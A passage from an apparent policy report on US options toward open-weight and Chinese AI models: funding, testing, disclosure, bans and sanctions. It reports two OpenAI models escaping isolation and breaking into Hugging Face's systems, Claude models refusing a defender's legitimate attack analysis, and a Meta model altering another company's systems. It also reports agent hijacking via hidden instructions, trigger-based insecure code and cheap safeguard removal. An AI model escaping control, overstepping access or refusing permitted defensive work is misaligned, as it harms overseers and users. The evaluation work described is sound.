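Lambert's campaign group, The ATOM Project, focuses more on research. It argues that American leadership in AI grew out of openly published work, and that American researchers had come to rely on Alibaba's Qwen models in some of the most active areas of study. It wants several American laboratories to build open models. Each laboratory would have at least 10,000 leading chips and a staff of fifty to a few hundred, and private companies, philanthropists and government agencies would share the cost.

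At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year. Five such laboratories would cost about $880 million before salaries, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every eight days in the third quarter of 2026. But the project made its estimate in 2025 and called 10,000 chips an entry point. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a cost of about $200 million to train a single frontier open-weight model in 2026, so each laboratory would probably now need more.

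The money would ideally pay for a complete range of models, from phone-sized to frontier, together with the data and code used to train them. Ergo and Muse Spark Open don't provide this, and Ergo's licence even forbids using the model to reconstruct its training data. A company that wants cheap customer service can do without that data, but researchers need it to learn how a particular ability arose during training.

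The project's obvious weakness is that it names many possible funders but makes none of them responsible for paying, and it warns that splitting the money among many small efforts would fail. It called for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Lambert's own account suggests that the best American open models were still largely irrelevant to demanding users 14 months later, and that the companies that then narrowed the gap were mostly pursuing their own commercial plans.

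### A market for safer models

Hedlin wants the federal government to make an advance market commitment. The government would set performance and safety standards and promise a fixed payment to any American developer whose open-weight model met them. Taxpayers would provide tens of billions of dollars, but only for finished models, and the government would take no shares in the companies.

Twenty billion dollars would cover a hundred training runs at $200 million each, which is a lot for open-weight developers. It is modest for the industry, since Anthropic spent about that much on computing in two quarters. Because developers would receive the money after training, a start-up like Arcee would still have to find investors to fund it, although the government's promise to pay should make investors easier to persuade.

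The standards would be difficult to write. AI models improve so quickly that a target set in January could be too easy by December, and developers would train their models for the tests that determined payment. The government might also pay companies for models they would have published anyway. Amazon, for example, released Ergo without a subsidy and could be among the first to qualify for one.

Hedlin also proposes that agencies favour secure American open-weight models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves. This would build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. Agencies would pay from existing budgets, but they could get worse tools if they put the preference ahead of quality.

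His third idea is for closed developers to sell distillation rights, so that an American open-weight company could legally train on the answers of the best closed models. This could save it much of the cost of catching up. But anyone could download the resulting model and train on it in turn, including the Chinese companies that Anthropic is trying to keep out. Anthropic would probably want a very high price for helping to create an open-weight competitor.

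Hedlin's main reason for spending the money is safety. He thinks American researchers are best placed to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities from models and making safeguards harder to strip away. Publishing good models with those protections would spread the protections around the world, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also argues that Washington would have more credibility when negotiating safety rules for open models if it had strong ones of its own to restrict. All of this depends on methods researchers haven't yet perfected, and on users choosing the safer model when a less restricted one is also free.

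### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 provides the best practical case for having strong open-weight models available. Two OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyze in detail the methods the models had used.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Brookings quotes the company as saying the models "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as carrying one out. The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Zhipu, that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. It provided valuable information about how the intrusion had occurred.

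GLM-5.2 was less capable at cybersecurity than the best closed models, but it carried out the work requested. A defender may not have time during an incident to persuade a supplier that its requests are legitimate. The defender may also want to keep evidence about its weaknesses on its own machines.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in presenting the incident this way, although the refusals it describes are specific and Anthropic could dispute them. Closed developers could fix much of the problem by giving verified security teams access to less restricted versions of their models, but that would help a well-known company such as Hugging Face more than a small hospital that had not gone through verification before an attack.

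The investigation supports the case for open weights more than the case for Chinese models. An American model with similar ability and as few refusals would have worked just as well. But Hugging Face had little choice in July because, according to Lambert, no American open-weight model came close to the leading Chinese ones.

### Releases that nobody can take back

GLM-5.2's willingness to help also worries opponents of open weights, because an attacker would get the same help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer revoke access, improve the safeguards or stop misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Users can also remove the safeguards. One day after Ergo's release, KIberblick reported that altered versions without its safeguards were already circulating. Amazon's licence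 forbids this, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone who is planning a crime.

The letter published by NVIDIA supports open-weight models but concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one developer. The first argument fits what happened at Hugging Face. But giving both sides the same model doesn't necessarily leave them even, because a defender has to find and repair every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one that was missed.

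Other critics question the motives of the companies raising the alarm. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Paul Roetzer, quoted by SmarterX, replies that people should listen when two fierce rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because both sell closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. We can't judge from either point whether Amodei is right about the danger.

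Closed models have caused harm too. An article in Tech Policy Press reports that a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's systems. The article concludes that the government should review open and closed models equally strictly before release. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the accident, but it meant Meta could still change or withdraw the model afterwards.

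The strongest reply is that refusing to publish an American model doesn't remove the Chinese ones. Anyone who wants an unrestricted model can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Ergo, which is about three months behind it, adds little danger. This argument works only while American open-weight models trail the Chinese ones. The proposals above aim to put the American models ahead, and an open-weight model more capable than the Chinese ones would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get before.

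To deal with this, Thinking Machines Lab has proposed a staged release that starts with access through a monitored service and moves towards publishing the weights only as evidence of safety accumulates. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends several levels of openness, based on demonstrated safety and the risks of each use. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the company's internal risk thresholds. Meta made that assessment itself, whereas the Manhattan Institute would require an independent evaluation.

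Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find problems and act on them before full release, but it also means the model is older by the time it comes out. Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when Amazon published it. Another three months of monitored access would have widened that gap to almost nine months, and Chinese developers could have published something better in that time.

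## Testing, restricting and penalizing Chinese models

Better American models may eventually win users back, but Congress and the Trump administration have also considered acting against the Chinese models. Supporters argue mainly that the models are a security risk and that several Chinese developers copied American models. The CSIS summary mentions neither reason. A restriction could therefore be justified for security reasons without slowing the American losses to Chinese models that Williams described.

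### What government testers found

Most of the public evidence on security comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email with little supervision. It hid hostile instructions in the material the agents had to read, an attack called agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

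By July 2026 at least one Chinese model resisted hijacking much better than the models CAISI had tested in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks tried on Zhipu's model succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against a system that kept inventing new attacks, though not as long as the closed American models. The weakness CAISI found in 2025 was specific to particular models, and a company choosing a Chinese model now would learn little from it.

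CAISI also tested safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. These tasks stated no malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

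Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes asked K3 to build exploits for 41 known flaws. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29.

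K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so a real one should usually be harder to attack. The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than they gave in the tests.

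The most serious claim, relayed by the House Homeland Security Committee, is an American developer's September report that a later Zhipu model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Anyone could now download an ability that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The committee adds that Chinese models can no longer safely be assumed to trail the American frontier by six months, but its own example is weak support for that because the gap was still five months.

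The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, as CyberScoop reports it, is about distillation and doesn't show that the resulting models are insecure.

### Chinese origin and open weights

Some of these risks come from a model's Chinese origin, and others come from releasing the weights of any capable model. The two kinds of risk call for different policies, although participants in the debate often conflate them.

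The risk of censorship comes from a model's Chinese origin. NIST listed it among the risks of DeepSeek's models, and CNAS says CAISI reported finding deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Censorship matters more for a news service or a school than for a program that summarises support calls. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency Reuters, uses Qwen and told Reuters it had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for accuracy and neutrality, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

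Hidden behaviour is harder to test for. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Someone may have trained the models to do this, or it may be a side effect of training them to avoid those topics. An ordinary coding test would miss it because it wouldn't mention those topics. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it, and the tester would still have to notice the flaw in the answer.

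Users often worry most about their data reaching China, but this risk depends on where the model runs. According to IANS, the committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk.

Misuse is a risk with any capable open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. According to the House committees, someone could, for an estimated $4,400, reduce the share of dangerous requests that Zhipu's newest model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Users could probably do the same to an equally capable American open-weight model.

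The committees also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but a ban on DeepSeek in the United States wouldn't have protected the banks, because the attacker was already breaking the law and could have used any other downloadable model that was good enough.

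Similarly, the Chinese military could keep using its copies of Chinese models even if every American company deleted theirs. The committees found a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. They note that large American companies use some of the same model families, but Airbnb's copy of Qwen, for example, doesn't help the Chinese army.

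### The House committees' report

The two committees published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, as well as classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. They also consulted frontier AI developers, who know a great deal about distillation and misuse, though some compete with the Chinese models under investigation.

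Three of the five main findings repeat points covered earlier: wide but poorly tracked use, the appeal of low prices, and a state strategy to make other countries dependent. Another finding concerns copying, and the committees add that American companies help by selling labelled training data to Chinese developers. They cite a Forbes report of about $500 million a year in such sales. The last finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in their behaviour and security.

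The committees' evidence of dependence is weaker than their warnings suggest. DoorDash might need six months to replace one model, but it said it could switch to alternatives for most of its other uses almost immediately. Bot Mutiny, which read about the first 20 of the 50 pages, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

The committees make 12 recommendations in five groups.

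| Group | What the committees want |
|---|---|
| Build the American alternative | a national open-weight initiative, with federal computing for developers and agencies as customers |
| Know what is running | a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | better exchange of warnings and stronger protection |
| Impose costs on illicit extraction | penalties for unauthorised distillation |
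| Set durable rules and work with allies | lasting rules, and cooperation with friendly countries |

The recommendations would also keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and federal contractors' work, with a few waivers, and out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Government testers would evaluate Chinese models systematically. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Smalley recommends a general ban.

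Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at first. The chairmen made their appeal hours after President Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The meeting may make the White House less willing to adopt the recommendations that would annoy Beijing, but it needn't affect those that help American developers.

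Congress had already begun work on both kinds of measure. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In April, House Republicans had proposed sanctions for distillation. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in the institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026) of "very arbitrary ad hoc governance" and a dysfunctional Congress.

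### Federal purchasing

A ban on federal purchases has the clearest legal basis, because Congress decides what agencies may buy. In 2018 Congress barred agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it. The committees' proposal for AI models appears narrower in one respect, since it covers a contractor's federal work and not necessarily the rest of its business. Under the proposal, a consultancy working for both the Treasury and a hotel chain could still use Qwen for the hotel chain.

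The government would first have to find the Chinese models it already uses. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Under a purchasing rule, contractors would have to certify what they use, so investigators wouldn't need to trace every copied file. A contractor that knowingly lies to get a government payment can owe three times the loss under the False Claims Act. That gives contractors a strong reason to question their suppliers, although a supplier could still deceive them.

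Agencies and their contractors would bear most of the cost. A large defence company could pay for a separate system that uses only approved models, but a small software supplier might stop bidding for federal work. The waiver would help if, for example, a government-run hospital needed a model for a language that no American open-weight model handled well.

### Disclosure

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that officials see this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. As of 20 November it wasn't clear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would lead to a formal rule.

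It is also unclear what legal power officials would use to make companies disclose which models they use. The securities regulator can require disclosures from listed companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but a rule for private start-ups would probably need a new law. Companies might also challenge a disclosure rule as compelled speech. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies state publicly when their products had not been found free of minerals from conflict areas. A requirement to name the model would be easier to defend than a warning label, though the defence would be weaker if officials openly wanted to shame companies.

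Enforcement is difficult because weights are easy to alter. Investigators can identify an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If they have the weights of both models, they can compare them statistically and often see that one came from the other. Investigators who can only use the finished product have to look for traces in its answers or in how it divides text into tokens. The public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi only because an independent developer identified the underlying model.

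An AI bill of materials would make this easier. Each supplier would record which model it started from, who developed that model, and what changes it made, then pass the record to the next company. A buyer could check the whole chain without examining any weights. The method depends on suppliers keeping honest records, and officials would have to decide how much Chinese ancestry makes a model count as Chinese. For example, a model trained on Qwen's answers contains none of Qwen's weights but may reproduce some of its behavior.

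Posting a notice costs very little, but a company may lose customers who misunderstand it. "Uses Qwen" could mean that messages go to Alibaba or that the model runs only on a server in Virginia. Airbnb gave Reuters a more informative reply, saying that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that the few Chinese ones ran only through approved American service providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the disclosure plan but said that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. Hidden behaviour in a model would be one such risk.

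### Mandatory testing

The US government doesn't need a Chinese developer's permission to test an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It needs money, staff and chips for this, but no new legal power. Congress would have to pass a law to stop American companies from offering untested models. That law could apply to Amazon or Microsoft, but it couldn't make Zhipu delay a release in Beijing.

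In June, CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. It also recommended that officials set out good testing practice for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. The joint assessment of K3 took seven days and appeared four days before Moonshot published the weights, so defenders had some warning.

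The faster assessment was less thorough. The institutes could run only some tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall ability in cyberattacks from a single benchmark. Three days might be enough to find out whether a model can build exploits, but looking for hidden behaviour could take months.

Testers also can't keep up with the derivative models that developers add to Hugging Face every day, any of which could contain a dangerous change. A testing mandate would therefore have to focus on the original models and on widely used versions. It would also make American companies wait to use new models. A three-week review would be a minor nuisance for an insurer but a serious handicap for a start-up competing with foreign companies that could use the new model immediately.

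CNAS's article argues that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. It calls for the government and industry to gather evidence about the models while Washington takes direct action against their developers. Testing is a good way to gather that evidence because it can distinguish safe uses from dangerous ones. If a test found that a model wrote unreliable code, for example, that would be a good reason to keep it out of a bank's security team, but not to stop people using it to sort photographs.

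### Import-style restrictions and a general ban

A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology from companies controlled by countries such as China. In 2024 the department used this power against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could stop American companies from buying access to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own services, where customers send data to the developer and officials can see who gets paid.

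The power is harder to apply to a free download, because the 1977 emergency powers law behind it exempts "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as informational materials, and a company that wanted to keep using Qwen could ask one to decide.

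Congress could avoid that dispute by passing a ban. Its 2024 law on TikTok applied to app stores and hosting companies, not users, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A law against Chinese models could likewise bar Hugging Face and American cloud companies from distributing them. But the court upheld the TikTok law largely because the app collected data on millions of Americans, and that reason hardly applies to a model running privately on an American server.

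Large companies would probably obey a ban because they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them. Anyone else could download the weights from a Chinese site or copy them from a friend, and investigators would rarely find out. A ban would therefore end most lawful use but have little effect on criminals. Researchers would also need an exemption to keep testing the models for flaws.

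The cost of a ban to users depends on what they can switch to. The company in the earlier example processes 10 billion input tokens a month, sends 80 percent of them to DeepSeek V4 Flash and the rest to GPT-5.5, and pays $11,120. If a ban led it to send everything to GPT-5.5, its bill would rise by $38,880 to $50,000. If it moved the easy work to Amazon's Ergo instead, its bill would rise by $6,880 to $18,000. Neither figure includes the cost of testing and adapting the replacement. A ban costs users much less when good American open-weight models are available, but there is also less reason to impose one in that case.

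In the first case, OpenAI would receive an extra $40,000 a month from the company. The main economic objection to a ban is that it would protect American developers by making American customers pay more. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained goes against free-market principles. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who also predict higher costs for American companies and consumers. Beijing has an interest in making this argument, but that doesn't make the cost calculation wrong.

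According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Nvidia gains from this advice, and so do customers who save money. The industry letter of 27 July instead defends open weights in general and, as CNAS notes, doesn't mention China. Its arguments about choice of supplier and defence against attacks apply just as well to American open-weight models, so one can accept those arguments and still favour restrictions on Chinese models.

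In July the administration was considering options short of a ban, including regulatory pressure, purchasing limits and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. A narrow restriction on the most sensitive uses, such as controlling a power grid, would address the danger of hidden behaviour at a much lower cost than a ban. Power grids have few operators, and they already deal with regulators, so officials could also inspect what they run.

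### Sanctions for distillation

Sanctions would punish the developer instead of the user. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider penalizing them. Penalties could include addition to the Commerce Department's blacklist, known as the Entity List, and sanctions under the 1977 emergency powers law, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously supported a distillation bill the same month.

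A company that wants to send American goods, software or technology to a business on the Entity List generally needs a licence. The list restricts what a listed Chinese company receives, but doesn't normally stop Americans from using what that company publishes. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face's staff used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in at the company. This suggests that a listing doesn't block American access to Chinese models, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes it as a way to do so.

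Treasury sanctions can go further by prohibiting Americans from doing any business with the company. Their effect on open-weight models would depend partly on the licence. A large American host needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, and sanctions on Moonshot would make that agreement illegal without Treasury permission. GLM-5.2's licence requires no agreement or payment, so a host could argue that it had no dealings with Zhipu. Many companies would probably drop the model anyway, on their lawyers' advice.

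Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such a watermark is a pattern in a model's answers that another model can pick up in training. It could show that a Chinese model learned from Claude's answers, but not whether its developer used fraudulent accounts, bought records from a reseller, or collected text that Claude's customers had posted online.

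Fedasiuk thinks Washington should sanction industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. A ban would also protect two or three frontier developers while harming every other company that builds on existing models. He believes existing law is sufficient and that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

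His distinction is a good one, but it makes the government's task harder, because officials would have to link fraudulent accounts to a particular developer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the September advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, which would give officials a starting point. In the Associated Press's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, compared separating illicit requests from legitimate ones to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He suggested that American developers share information and that the government help them coordinate.

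Chan also doubted in April that Trump would want to upset Xi before a planned visit to Beijing. AsiaOne reports that by late November American officials hadn't restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, despite the summer's threats.

### Users outside the United States

American purchasing rules, disclosure rules and bans don't apply to a bank in Jakarta or a developer in Kampala. Both could keep using Qwen, and a ban might give them an advantage over American competitors who had to pay more for other models. A ban could also hurt American products abroad. If Anysphere had to rebuild Composer on a more expensive model, foreign programmers might choose a cheaper tool built on Kimi.

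A US ban on Chinese models would address part of the problem described in the reconstructed CSIS argument. It would keep cheap substitutes out of the American market, so OpenAI and Anthropic could charge more at home and spend the extra income on their next models. But their foreign customers could still switch to Chinese models, and the number of people abroad who build on those models wouldn't fall.

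Restrictions on distribution would have some effect abroad because Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, is an American company. Foreign users would have to find the weights elsewhere, which would be easy for a company that already uses Alibaba's cloud but inconvenient for a student. Many would probably switch to ModelScope, the Chinese model library, and the US government would lose track of downloads it can now count.

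Sanctions have a wider effect because foreign banks and cloud companies often avoid sanctioned businesses to protect their access to the dollar. Sanctions could, for instance, disrupt Alibaba's sales of computing in Southeast Asia. Free copies of the models would still circulate, and some governments might see the sanctions as a reason to depend less on American suppliers too.

The CNAS article favours going "on offense against China's AI developers", which it accuses of smuggling American-designed chips and using data centres abroad to get round export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such remote access. Unlike rules about American customers, limits on computing power could delay the next Chinese models for users everywhere. They might also give Chinese companies more reason to publish weights, since a chip shortage is one of their main motives for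 doing so.

Published tests could influence foreign buyers without restricting their choices. A ministry in Nairobi choosing a model for tax records has good reason to care whether hidden instructions in an email can hijack the model. It would be more likely to trust the results if they came from several countries, as with the British and American assessment of K3, and if the testers examined American models in the same way. If the US government used the tests to justify a ban that also enriched American companies, foreign officials might reasonably discount the results.

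Even a ministry that trusted the tests would need an alternative to Chinese models. The American models proposed in the committees' first group of recommendations would meet that need if they suited the ministry's budget, hardware and languages.
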